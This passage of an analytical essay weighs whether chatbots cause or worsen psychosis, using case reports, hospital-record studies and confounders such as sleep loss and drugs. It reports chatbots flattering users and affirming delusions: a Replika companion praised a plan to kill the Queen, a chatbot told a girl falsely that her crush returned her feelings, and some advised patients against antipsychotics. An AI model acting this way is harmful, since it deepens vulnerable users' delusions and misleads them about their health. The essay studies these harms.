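After a disagreement with his parents, he went to a hotel, where he began to feel that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of his work. He called the police, who brought him to the emergency department at Dartmouth-Hitchcock, a hospital in New Hampshire. His conversation there was disorganised and kept drifting off the point. He said he was writing about AI "quantum research", on topics including "ritual thermodynamics" and the use of memes as weapons. He had asked AI questions and used it to compile data and generate symbols, one of which he believed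 resembled a symbol from his childhood. His father said he had been agitated, yelling about AI and hardly sleeping because he was working longer and longer hours with it.

The patient's father also said his son was using cannabis, testosterone and human growth hormone. A urine test supported this, as did low levels of two hormones that prompt the body to make testosterone and that fall when a man takes steroids. The doctors offered to admit him, but he declined. They could not admit him against his will because he posed no imminent danger and drugs had contributed so much to his state. He went home the next day.

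On the sceptical reading, Mr A had the same illness as before. He was again taking the kinds of drug that had made him psychotic in the past, and he developed delusions of persecution, reference and grandeur, all of which are much older than computers. His delusions were about AI because he worked with it all day, and a radar engineer with the same habits in 1950 might have had delusions about radar.

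Caldwell and Ho think AI probably did make him worse. He felt he had to work ever longer hours with it and gave up sleep to do so, which may have worsened his symptoms and driven him back to work. This is plausible, but it does not depend on anything the AI wrote, since he could have lost the same sleep over a novel or a computer game. Steroids and early psychosis can also keep people awake, so the illness may have caused the long hours.

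The symbols are a better reason to suspect that the AI played a part. A program that produces images on request can supply as much material for a delusion of reference as the user asks for. If Mr A generated two hundred symbols, at least one would probably remind him of something from his childhood. A television viewer also sees pictures, but cannot keep requesting new ones until one seems meaningful.

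Two missing facts would help decide between these readings. Caldwell and Ho do not describe what the patient believed during his earlier psychosis. If he had thought then that unseen forces were after him for some other reason, AI would look much more like a new theme for the same illness. They also saw him for only about a day, so it is not known whether he recovered when he stopped the drugs, when he stopped working with AI, or at all. They quote nothing that the AI wrote to him. Their subtitle refers to "AI psychosis" alongside substance-induced psychosis, as though he had two illnesses, but their account describes only one, with drugs as a likely cause and AI as its theme.

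### A television does not answer back

The main reply to the sceptics is that a chatbot responds to the patient's particular belief. Torous himself notes that he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, because television only works one way, but he cannot say the same of a chatbot, which really does reply to what they write. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* adds that language models, unlike earlier technologies, help to generate the content as the conversation proceeds.

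A woman might think that a newsreader's tie is a signal to her. Her belief does not affect which tie the newsreader wears, but if she types it into a chatbot, the reply will be about the tie and may suggest what the colour means.

A chatbot's tendency to agree with users could also make delusions involving it harder to treat. According to the Mind Hacks post, technology-related delusions had a good outlook because patients could test them against reality. In one case from that period, a patient and a clinician used the internet together and found evidence against the patient's belief. A patient who tests a belief by asking an agreeable chatbot may become more confident in it.

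In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, the leading sceptical commentary, the Swedish psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson argue that AI psychosis is "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". But they also write that interactivity may change the risk, because it makes it easier for the technology to collude with a delusion. They want developers to build chatbots that detect psychotic ideas, stop affirming them and steer the user towards help. These changes would have little point if chatbots only supplied the content of delusions.

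A sceptic could answer that the internet was already interactive, because other people reply on it. Bokhari and colleagues discuss the "gangstalking" videos that people post on YouTube as evidence that organised groups are harassing them, a practice that can reinforce the belief. No one examined the people who post these videos, so they may not be psychotic. But a believer has to find others who share the belief, and those people have their own suspicions to discuss. A chatbot will discuss the user's suspicions at any hour and has no competing version of its own.

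The reply fits the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. As *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts, he believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from the *Star Wars* films, and told this to "Sarai", his girlfriend on the chatbot app Replika. Sarai replied that she was impressed, and later called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise". Doctors later judged that he was psychotic. His delusion was about *Star Wars* and the Queen, so it would be odd to describe Sarai as merely its content, though he might have gone to Windsor without her encouragement. The reply also fits the Danish student and the London man, whose chatbot told him he was probably not manic.

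It does not fit Mr A, at least on the published evidence, or the Vanderbilt patients with AI-themed delusions and no recorded chatbot use. It fits only one of the two episodes Pierre and colleagues describe in Ms A. In the first, the chatbot encouraged her search for her brother, but her later fear that ChatGPT was taking over her phone resembles what Burns and colleagues' patients had been saying for years.

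## Did the illness start before the chatbot use, and what else could explain it?

If a chatbot brings on psychosis in someone who was well, the heavy use must come before the first symptoms. Psychiatrists who think chatbots worsen an existing illness expect many patients to have had symptoms first. Sceptics can accept either order, because they expect familiar causes such as lost sleep and drugs to explain the illness. The case reports have large gaps, but they include enough dates and medical details to compare these explanations.

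### Seven patients compared

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists 35 published "cases", but most are reviews, commentaries or studies of groups, and one is Østergaard's 2023 editorial, which described no patients. The paper also summarises a series of three autistic patients, at least one of whom had mania with psychotic features, but does not report when the mania began.

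The table below covers seven patients who used a chatbot or similar program at length and whom clinicians described individually. Five rows draw on Pierre and colleagues, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, Shah and Morrin, Caldwell and Ho and Aquilina. The other two cover the Danish student and the woman who used an AI storytelling platform.

| Patient | First sign of illness | Start of heavy chatbot use | Sleep | Drugs and medicines | Psychiatric history | Treatment | Outcome |
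|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A, 26 | Sense that she was "supposed to find" an AI version of her brother | At about the same time | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Methylphenidate, venlafaxine | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Antipsychotics; doctors stopped the stimulant | Well after a week; relapse at three months |
| Danish student, twenties | Elation, eight weeks before admission | About three months before admission | About eight hours a night; less on one trip | None; a little alcohol | None | One sedative injection | Well at seven months |
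| "Noah" patient, 19 | Coded messages, before treatment | During the first weeks of treatment | Unknown | Paliperidone, with missed doses | Social anxiety | Paliperidone injections; limits on the chatbot | Weaker delusions at three months |
| London man, thirties | Strange behaviour after taking drugs | The same week | About five hours in six nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | None | Olanzapine for part of the time; "no ChatGPT" | Recovery over several weeks |
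| Mr A, 41 | Unknown | Unknown; hours had been rising | Very little | Cannabis, testosterone, growth hormone | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Declined admission | Unknown |
| Girl, 13 | Bizarre behaviour, in the week before hospital | Chat log begins three months before hospital | None for a week | Energy drinks | Anxiety, depressive symptoms | Olanzapine, benzodiazepines | Mania gone in three weeks; later depression |
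| Storytelling user, early forties | Voices, several days before hospital | Began about six months before, rising to 8–10 hours a day | One or two hours a night | Unknown | None | Unknown | Unknown |

In three of the seven patients (the student, the girl and the storytelling user), the chatbot use began well before the first recorded symptom. The 19-year-old was ill first. Ms A's unusual idea and her use of GPT-4o appeared at about the same time. The London man had already taken the drugs when the conversation began. Nobody recorded when Mr A's illness or his heavy use began.

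Whether the illness or the chatbot use came first is less certain than the table suggests. A chat log dates the first message to the minute, but relatives may miss the first weeks of an illness, as they may have done with the student. The illness can then seem to have started after the chatbot use when it actually started before.

Five of the patients had slept very little, and four had taken drugs, medicines or a lot of caffeine that might have contributed. The student is the only patient whose doctors looked into both sleep and substance use and found that neither was a good explanation. For the others, if sleep or substance use isn't mentioned, that may only mean nobody asked about it.

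### When the illness causes the chatbot use

A person may talk to a chatbot all night because he is becoming ill. Researchers call this reverse causation, meaning that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Someone in the first days of mania may wake at three in the morning full of plans and tell them to a chatbot because nobody else is awake. A month later, his family may date the illness from that night because the chatbot use was the first sign they noticed.

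*From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, a review of drug-induced mania, identifies disturbed sleep as the most consistent early symptom of mania, with a median prevalence of 77 per cent across 17 studies. Many people in early mania are therefore awake at night whether or not they use a chatbot. In other psychoses, early symptoms may lead people to use chatbots. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, people in the early stages of a first episode often use search engines to look up their delusional perceptions, and chatbots can now replace those searches.

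The best figures come from *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026), which surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. It used a questionnaire that screens for early psychotic symptoms and the distress they cause. People with high scores were no more likely than the rest to have tried AI. But among those who had tried it, 22 per cent of high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of low scorers. These high scorers were also more likely to think of it as a therapist (46 against 22 per cent) and to say that it helped them make sense of secret messages meant only for them (24 against 7 per cent).

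Suppose that chatbots have no effect on psychosis, that all new cases among young adults come from the high-scoring group, and that people in this group are equally likely to become ill however often they use AI. Even then, 22 per cent of new patients would have been using AI several times a day, more than twice the rate among young people at low risk. A psychiatrist seeing these patients might reasonably, but wrongly, suspect the chatbot.

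The survey cannot show that this happens, because Buck and Maheux asked about symptoms and AI use at the same time. They say that either could influence the other, or that something else, such as loneliness, could increase both. More than a quarter of the sample had a high score on the questionnaire, which is a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis. High scorers were not clearly more likely to have long sessions. Thirteen per cent of them typically spent more than half an hour at a time, compared with 10 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the many-hour conversations in the case reports.

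Even if illness led a patient to start using a chatbot heavily, the replies could still have done harm afterwards. Separating the two effects would take repeated measurements, which researchers have already used to study sleep. *Severe Sleep Deprivation Causes Hallucinations and a Gradual Progression Toward Psychosis* (Waters, Chiu and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which patients' psychotic symptoms worsened about a day after they slept less. A similar study could compare chat logs with daily symptom ratings to see whether long conversations tend to come before or after bad days.

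### How much can lost sleep explain?

Sleep deprivation can produce psychotic symptoms in healthy people. Researchers may no longer keep volunteers awake for more than about two days, so Waters and colleagues went back to older experiments. They found 21 studies of 760 healthy people who had stayed awake for between one night and eleven. All but one study recorded changes in perception, and the symptoms developed in a fairly regular order:

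- After 24 to 48 hours: distorted vision, anxiety, irritability and a feeling of unreality.
- After 48 to 90 hours: complex hallucinations and disordered thinking.
- After 72 hours: delusions, by which time the person resembled someone with acute psychosis.

One volunteer who went without sleep came to feel responsible for the conflict between Egypt and Israel. In many cases, but not all, the symptoms went away after a period of normal sleep. People varied a great deal. In the largest study, only 11 per cent of the 350 soldiers who went without sleep for 112 hours reported changes in perception.

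Even if Ms A did not sleep at all between her long shift and the sleepless night that followed, she had probably been awake for about two and a half days at most. Healthy people usually have to go without sleep for longer than that before they develop delusions. The one study that found no changes in perception is also relevant to her, because it followed medical interns who got a little sleep during a 32-hour period. Psychosis is uncommon after the long shifts that medical staff often work.

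Her symptoms do not fit sleep deprivation alone very well either. In the experiments, sleep loss affected vision more often than any other sense, but Pierre and colleagues describe no hallucinations in Ms A. The London man, who had slept even less, denied having any.

Lost sleep is a more convincing explanation if it brought on mania. *Sleep and psychiatric disorders* reports that when doctors deliberately keep patients with bipolar depression awake as a treatment, 5 to 10 per cent switch into mania or hypomania. That is about the same rate as with antidepressants, one of which Ms A was taking. *Sleep and Postpartum Psychosis* describes a study of 870 mothers with bipolar disorder, a quarter of whom named sleep loss as a trigger of their episodes. But patients may remember a sleepless week as the cause of an episode that had already begun. Also, according to *From Pharmacological Trigger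 to Manic State*, the best-known study to follow patients over time found that lost sleep predicted depressive symptoms, but not mania, over six months.

Sleeplessness is common before a first episode of psychosis even when no chatbot is involved. *Sleep Disturbances, Psychosis Symptoms, and Suicidal Ideation in First Episode Psychosis* reports interviews with patients about the period before they fell ill. All of them described sleep loss that began gradually and became severe, and most said they eventually went several days without sleeping.

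Even so, chatbot use can itself cause the lost sleep. If someone stays awake because of a conversation with a chatbot and the lack of sleep then makes her manic, the chatbot is part of the cause, even if its replies were entirely sensible. Ms A stayed awake for the first 36 hours because of work unrelated to the chatbot, but she spent the next night talking to it. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* describes a theory, which it attributes to Wehr and colleagues, that the various triggers of mania all work by reducing sleep, and that mania then reduces it further. After the first few nights, it could be very hard to tell whether the chatbot is keeping a patient awake or the patient is using it because he is already awake.

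### Stimulants, cannabis and psychedelics

Psychosis is a rare side effect of prescribed stimulants. In 2019 Lauren Moran and colleagues reported on more than 220,000 Americans aged 13 to 25 who had started taking one for ADHD. About one in 1,000 of those taking methylphenidate developed a new psychosis, compared with about one in 500 of those taking amphetamine. The study had no untreated group, so some of these patients might have become psychotic without the drug. The risk is so small that methylphenidate alone is unlikely to explain Ms A's illness, though the drug can make a lack of sleep worse.

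The figures for cannabis are higher. In 2019, Marta Di Forti and colleagues compared 901 patients with a first episode of psychosis, mostly in Europe, with 1,237 people from the same areas. Daily cannabis users had about three times the odds of a psychotic disorder compared with people who had never used it, and daily users of high-potency cannabis had nearly five times the odds. Reverse causation may account for part of this too. Mr A was using cannabis and testosterone when he fell ill. Cannabis and steroids had made him psychotic before, and that history is better evidence about his case than any average.

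In 2024, Daniel Myran and colleagues used health records from Ontario, Canada, to study people who had needed emergency care because of a hallucinogen. About 4 per cent were diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder within three years, compared with 0.15 per cent of the general population. Other drug use and earlier mental illness explained much of this gap, but the risk was still about 3.5 times as high after the researchers allowed for them. People who need emergency care have probably had unusually bad reactions, and the study was about schizophrenia, whereas the London man had mania. Still, the figures support his doctors' view that the drugs were a more likely cause than ChatGPT, for which nobody has a comparable estimate of risk.

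### The girl with a fever

The 13-year-old in Aquilina's report, published in June 2026, had a fever, cold symptoms, a fast heartbeat, confusion and sleeplessness. She talked rapidly and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians.

Fever with new confusion can be a sign of encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. One form, in which the immune system attacks receptors on nerve cells, often affects girls and young women and can look like a psychiatric illness at first. Infections can also cause delirium, which is confusion that typically comes and goes. Doctors therefore admitted her to a children's ward for extensive tests, but found no underlying physical disease. Aquilina does not list the tests, but thinks the girl probably had a viral illness and mentions that she had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

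A virus could have made her feverish and briefly confused, but it poorly explains weeks of mania and the depressive episode that followed. Bipolar disorder, her eventual diagnosis, explains both better. The virus, the caffeine and the lack of sleep may have determined when the first episode began.

The chatbot could have contributed by keeping her awake and by supplying some of the content of her psychosis. She later said that she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it, so she may have been short of sleep long before the final week. She asked it about past lives and ancestral practices, received replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers, and later heard her ancestors' voices. The chatbot had also told her, falsely, that someone she liked felt the same way, and Aquilina lists romantic rejection and schoolwork among the pressures on her.

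The log began about three months before she came to hospital, and her parents described bizarre behaviour only in the last week. If the illness started that week, she had used the chatbot for most of those three months without becoming psychotic. This fits a gradual effect of the chatbot, but it fits equally well with a bipolar illness that began when she caught a virus and stopped sleeping. Her parents discovered the messages only after taking her phone away, so they may have missed earlier changes.

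### Stopping and restarting the chatbot

Ms A's relapse resembles a test for drug side effects in which doctors stop a medicine ("dechallenge") and then restart it ("rechallenge"). If a patient's rash disappears both times she stops penicillin and reappears when she restarts it, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Stopping chatbot use to see whether the psychosis ends works best as a test when nothing else changes and the illness would otherwise have continued. The second condition often isn't met, because brief psychotic and manic episodes can end without treatment. Also, while the body clears most drugs within days, a person can keep believing something long after the conversation that convinced them. The chatbot may therefore have helped to start a delusion even if the delusion continues after the patient loses access to the chatbot.

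Ms A's case makes it hard to separate ChatGPT's effect from other possible causes. She stopped methylphenidate and apparently ChatGPT at about the same time and later resumed both, while her other medicines and her sleep also changed.

Doctors use a checklist called the Naranjo scale to assess whether a drug caused a reaction. On one reasonable scoring, ChatGPT gets two points because the patient's first episode followed its use, one because she improved without it and two because she relapsed after resuming it. It loses one because other causes could explain the illness. The total is four, which the scale labels "possible". Methylphenidate gets the same points plus one because doctors already know it can cause psychosis, and its total of five is labelled "probable". The scale wasn't designed for chatbots, and it can't show which of two possible causes is responsible when both stop and restart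 together.

The timing of the relapse favours sleep loss as the explanation. Ms A had resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, and her medicines, well before she became ill again. Of these factors, only severe sleep loss came shortly before both episodes. The relapse was also not a true rechallenge with the same chatbot, because she had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Her later history might give a clearer answer, because she planned to use ChatGPT only for work. If she became psychotic again after a few nights of poor sleep, the chatbot would look less important.

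The Danish student's case is almost the reverse, because he kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital and seemed to improve anyway. He later admitted hiding his symptoms there, but the staff also recorded that his movements and thinking slowed and that he became less easily distracted. These changes are harder to fake than giving up a delusion, so some of the improvement was probably real.

Since he took no antipsychotic either, ChatGPT cannot have been keeping the episode at full strength, at least in a quiet ward away from his thesis and his family's troubles. It could still have helped start the illness.

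For the other treated patients, several things changed at once, so their cases don't show which change helped. The London man lost access to ChatGPT while he was recovering from the drugs, catching up on sleep and taking olanzapine. The girl lost her phone at about the time she began treatment. The 19-year-old's improvement closely followed his injections, but his chatbot use also fell over the same three months. Doctors could learn more by changing the chatbot use first and waiting a few days before changing anything else, but delaying treatment for someone who was acutely psychotic would be hard to justify.

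### A poisoning from a chatbot's advice

One published case easily passes the dechallenge test, in which symptoms ease once the exposure stops, but the exposure was to bromide, a poison. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and the doctors held him for psychiatric care and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic. His blood tests had shown an extremely high chloride level, which was an important clue because bromide can interfere with the test for chloride.

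The man wanted to cut chloride from his diet because he had decided it was bad for him. He said he had asked ChatGPT what could replace it, and that bromide was among the answers. He used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. Doctors once prescribed bromide as a sedative, but too much causes confusion and psychosis. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. The psychosis gradually cleared after he stopped taking bromide and received fluids and other care. He came off risperidone before going home and remained well at follow-up.

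The evidence that bromide made him psychotic is much stronger than the evidence implicating the chatbot in any of the seven cases. Doctors measured the bromide, already knew its effects, and saw him recover after he stopped taking it. The evidence that ChatGPT led him to take bromide is weaker, because his doctors never saw the conversation and could not check what he had asked or whether the reply included a warning. As Dolan suggests, the chatbot may have listed bromide only as a chemical relative of chloride.

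By contrast, Ms A's doctors could read what ChatGPT had written to her, but they could not establish how much it had contributed to her illness.

The Seattle man's psychosis came from a poison, and a single wrong sentence in a book could have led him to take it. It did not depend on a long or flattering conversation. His case shows that bad medical advice from a chatbot can indirectly cause psychosis, but it is not evidence about whether talking to one can make a person deluded. Anyone who counts his case as AI-associated psychosis should keep it separate from cases like Ms A's.

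Two of the seven patients, the 19-year-old and the London man, had both problems, because the chatbot they had come to trust over many hours also advised them against taking an antipsychotic.

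## How often hospital records show it

Case reports cannot show how common AI-associated psychosis is, because nobody knows how many similar patients went unreported. Two research teams, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, each tried to find out by searching a whole health service's notes. In each place, doctors' notes linked chatbot use to worse delusions or psychosis in only one or two of every 10,000 patients. The number of patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot is probably higher, because doctors can only record the chatbot use they hear about. The number of patients chatbots actually made worse could be higher or lower.

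### Denmark: 38 patients out of nearly 54,000

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard carried out the Danish review, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*. They used records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which treat inpatients, outpatients and emergencies in a population of about 1.4 million. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the records held more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025.

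The team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings such as "ChatGBT", which they collected by asking ChatGPT how people most often get its name wrong. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read these independently and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients, including:

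- Delusions: 11 patients whose delusions got worse.
- Suicide and self-harm: six patients whose suicidal thoughts seemed to worsen or who asked the chatbot about ways to injure themselves.
- Eating disorders: five patients who used it to fixate on counting calories.
- Other conditions: a few whose mania worsened, and others with obsessive-compulsive disorder who used the chatbot compulsively to relieve intrusive thoughts.

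The team also found 32 patients whose use seemed constructive. They used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, as a kind of informal talk therapy, or for company when they were lonely. Another 20 used them to organise practical tasks. Helpful or practical use therefore appeared in more patients' notes than harmful use did, but this is weak evidence of which is more common, because doctors have much more reason to record that a chatbot is feeding a patient's delusion than that it helped her plan her shopping.

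Some press coverage misread the figure of 32. Gioino (2026), in *Chatbots are 'constantly validating everything' even when you're suicidal*, wrote that chatbots had relieved loneliness in "only 32" cases out of nearly 54,000 records. Those 32 cases also included other uses, and staff had not routinely asked the other patients about chatbots. Harm, at 38 cases, would look almost as rare by the same calculation.

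### Vanderbilt: 28 patients out of 215,712

Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt studied a narrower group, only patients diagnosed with psychosis. They first posted their review as a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, and published it in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded notes unrelated to AI.

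According to *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, a Russian news article by Лищук (2026), the team kept 187 of more than 578,000 patient encounters. These involved 73 people aged 17 to 81, about two-thirds of them men, with a median age of 32. Three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups.

| Group | Patients | In a first episode | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
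| AI psychosis (linked to chatbot use) | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 | 29% |

The raters then assigned the chatbot one of the four roles in each of the 28 AI psychosis cases. It was an amplifier in 18, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in one. Psychiatric News leaves out the co-author case.

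The number of amplifiers is large partly because of how the team defined its groups. Raters put patients in the AI psychosis group if using a chatbot had made their symptoms worse, and an amplifier is a chatbot that makes existing symptoms worse.

The rating system has not been validated. Before relying on it, researchers would need to check, for example, whether raters at another hospital would sort the same patients the same way, and whether patients in the amplifier group improve more than the others when they stop using the chatbot. The review also covers only one medical centre, whose doctors may ask about chatbots more or less often than doctors elsewhere.

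### One or two patients in 10,000

The Vanderbilt records included 28 cases among 215,712 patients, or about 1.3 per 10,000. The Danish records included 11 patients with worsened delusions among nearly 54,000, or about 2 per 10,000. The difference could easily be due to chance, because with so few cases, the Danish data are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1 to 3.6 per 10,000.

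There are also several reasons not to compare the two rates too closely.

The Vanderbilt total includes everyone who received mental health care, many of whom presumably came for depression or anxiety and had never been psychotic. A rate among patients with psychosis would be more useful to doctors treating them. If one in twenty of the 215,712 patients had psychosis, the rate would be 28 cases in about 10,800 patients, or roughly 26 per 10,000. If one in ten had it, the rate would be about 13 per 10,000.

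The Danish records were also much fuller, with about 185 notes per patient, while the Vanderbilt patients averaged fewer than three encounters each. One encounter can produce several notes, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, the Danish patients had many more chances to mention a chatbot to staff.

On the other hand, the Danish search terms were narrower and would have missed a note that said only that the patient "talks to an AI". At Vanderbilt, "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis. If the Danish search missed a similar share, the true number of recorded cases would be about 20 instead of 11, or nearly 4 per 10,000. That estimate is probably too high, because notes for some of the other 13 Vanderbilt patients may have contained "chatbot", which the Danish team also searched for.

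The periods differ too. The Danish period began about three months before ChatGPT was released and ended in June 2025, just before heavy press coverage began. The Vanderbilt search continued until April 2026, when far more patients and doctors had heard of AI psychosis.

All these adjustments leave the recorded rate low, which fits the missing wave of patients that Torous described to Harvard.

### What doctors do not hear about

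Staff in the Danish service did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. As Petrova explains, the team could find a case only if the patient mentioned a chatbot and somebody wrote it down.

Surveys suggest that hospital notes may leave out most patients who use chatbots for their mental health. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that 25 to 50 per cent of people use them this way. Even 25 per cent of the Danish patients would be about 13,500 people, but staff mentioned chatbots in the notes of only 126. The comparison is rough, because some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots, and there are almost no estimates for psychiatric patients. But even if the real share was only 5 per cent, staff would have mentioned chatbots in the notes of fewer than one in twenty of these users.

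Dividing the recorded rate by the share of cases that reach the notes gives an estimate of the true rate. If doctors ask one patient in five about chatbots, half of the patients with a problem admit to it when asked, and doctors record everything they are told, then one case in ten reaches the notes. The true rates would then be about 13 per 10,000 at Vanderbilt and 20 per 10,000 in Denmark. If only one case in fifty reaches the notes, they would be 65 and 100 per 10,000.

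This calculation assumes that doctors choose at random whom to ask, which is unlikely. If a hospital had 1,000 psychotic patients and a chatbot had made 20 of them worse, doctors who asked 100 patients at random would find about two of the 20, and multiplying by ten would give the right answer. If they instead asked the 100 who keep talking about computers, they might find 15, and multiplying by ten would give 150. Nobody knows which case is closer to what happened in Denmark or Tennessee.

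Some cases may also appear in the notes but be misclassified. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models alongside their doctors, some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have written to it. A man might tell his psychiatrist that he talks to ChatGPT when he is lonely, but not that he mostly writes about people he believes are following him. A rater who saw only what he disclosed would reasonably count his use as neutral or even constructive.

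Sakata's count also suggests that doctors who look for these cases find more of them. He counted twelve patients in less than eight months, while all of Vanderbilt averaged about one a month after GPT-4o came out. But he may have used looser criteria, and San Francisco probably has more heavy AI users than Tennessee.

Østergaard told Aarhus University that his team was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". That is very likely true of patients who use a chatbot while psychotic. It is less certain for patients whom a chatbot has harmed, because some of the 11 might have got worse anyway. If a doctor writes that a patient has been asking ChatGPT about surveillance and is more frightened than last month, a reader may connect the two, but the patient may also have stopped his medicine. If doctors questioned patients better, they would find many more like him, but they wouldn't learn how many of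 them the chatbot had made worse.

### Are first-episode patients especially vulnerable?

At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" because what is happening to them is confusing. A patient in a first episode may ask a chatbot what a frightening idea means, whereas someone who has had schizophrenia for years may recognise it as a symptom.

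Sheffield's explanation is plausible, and if it is right, early-intervention clinics would be the best place to start asking about chatbots. She also applies it to people at clinical high risk, who have had at most mild or brief symptoms. The review cannot test whether it applies to them, because the team excluded the records of anyone whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis.

*Psychiatric News* also reversed the finding in its headline, which said that AI psychosis was more common in first-episode patients. The review shows that first episodes were common among patients with AI psychosis. Comparing the rates of AI psychosis would require knowing how many first-episode patients and how many others with psychosis Vanderbilt treated. If it treated 2,000 first-episode patients and 8,000 others, the rate would be six times as high in the first group. If it treated 5,000 of each, the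 rate would be only about one and a half times as high.

The other two groups partly make up for the missing total because they show how common first episodes are among other psychotic patients whose notes mention AI. Of those 45 patients, 11 (24 per cent) were in a first episode, well below the 61 per cent.

Even so, the way doctors take notes could account for some of the difference. When someone arrives with psychosis for the first time, doctors usually take a long history and ask the family what has changed. They are much less likely to do this when a patient comes for a regular prescription. The raters counted an AI psychosis case as part of a first episode if staff had recorded chatbot use when the patient first came in with psychotic symptoms. Harmless uses, such as finding recipes, probably come up in routine conversation with patients whom staff have known for years, so one would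 expect few first episodes in the neutral group.

Age may also matter. The patients with AI psychosis were significantly younger than the others, and young people are more likely both to be in a first episode and to use chatbots heavily. Comparing patients of the same age would help show whether the stage of the illness matters apart from age.

The numbers are also small. The comparison with the AI-themed group, 17 of 28 against 8 of 28, has a p-value of 0.03, so if the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a hundred. If one of the 17 had been psychotic before, a standard exact test would give a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison with the neutral group is stronger, with a p-value of 0.006, but that group's notes are the most likely to come from routine appointments.

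Patients with AI psychosis more often had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, as one would expect in a first episode, when doctors often wait before settling on a diagnosis. They did not differ significantly from the other patients in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts, although a group with so many first episodes might be expected to have fewer past admissions. But with only 28 patients, the team could have missed a fairly large difference.

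### Did GPT-4o produce more cases?

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after the release in May 2024 of GPT-4o, the model known for flattering its users. The search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so recorded cases rose from about one every four months to about one a month. If cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have come after the release. Chance alone would produce 24 or more only about once in 800 tries, so the increase was almost certainly real.

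But the number of people using chatbots also rose. OpenAI reported about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023. By October 2025 its chief executive put the figure at 800 million, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. These figures are worldwide, and use in Tennessee may have grown at a different pace. But if it grew at anything like that rate, the number of cases could have risen four and a half times without any change in the risk to each user.

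The Danish team found a clear increase over time in notes about potentially harmful chatbot use. Østergaard told Aarhus University that part of the increase was probably due to doctors becoming more aware of chatbots. In early 2023, a doctor whose patient said he was getting messages from a computer program might have written only that he was preoccupied with the internet, while two years later the same doctor would probably have asked which program it was.

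It is also unclear how many of the 24 patients used GPT-4o. The records of 13 of the full 28 matched a keyword other than "ChatGPT", so those patients may have used another company's chatbot. GPT-5 also replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, so for about eight of the 23 months after GPT-4o's release, most ChatGPT users were probably using a newer model.

That change offers a better test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o when mental health experts compared their replies in difficult conversations about mental health. If GPT-4o's flattery was the main reason for the rise, new cases per user should have fallen from late 2025, even if the total number of users kept growing.

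The 17 patients with neutral use offer another comparison. Flattery should not affect how often doctors note that a patient uses a chatbot to look up recipes, but wider use and greater awareness should. If 14 or 15 of the 17 also came after May 2024, their timing would match that of the AI psychosis cases, and wider use and awareness could explain most of the pattern without GPT-4o. If they were spread evenly over the whole period, the case against the model would be much stronger.

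### What OpenAI's 0.07 per cent measures

OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is more than five times the share of Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis (0.013 per cent). The two percentages measure different things, so the gap does not mean that hospitals are missing four cases out of five.

OpenAI counted people who seemed unwell in their messages, whether or not the chatbot had contributed to their illness. A woman who has had schizophrenia for twenty years and tells ChatGPT about the voices she hears would count, even if it advised her to call her doctor. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users resemble the general population, more than 2.5 million of them have it, which is over four times the number of people in OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI's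 figure would therefore not be surprising even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis.

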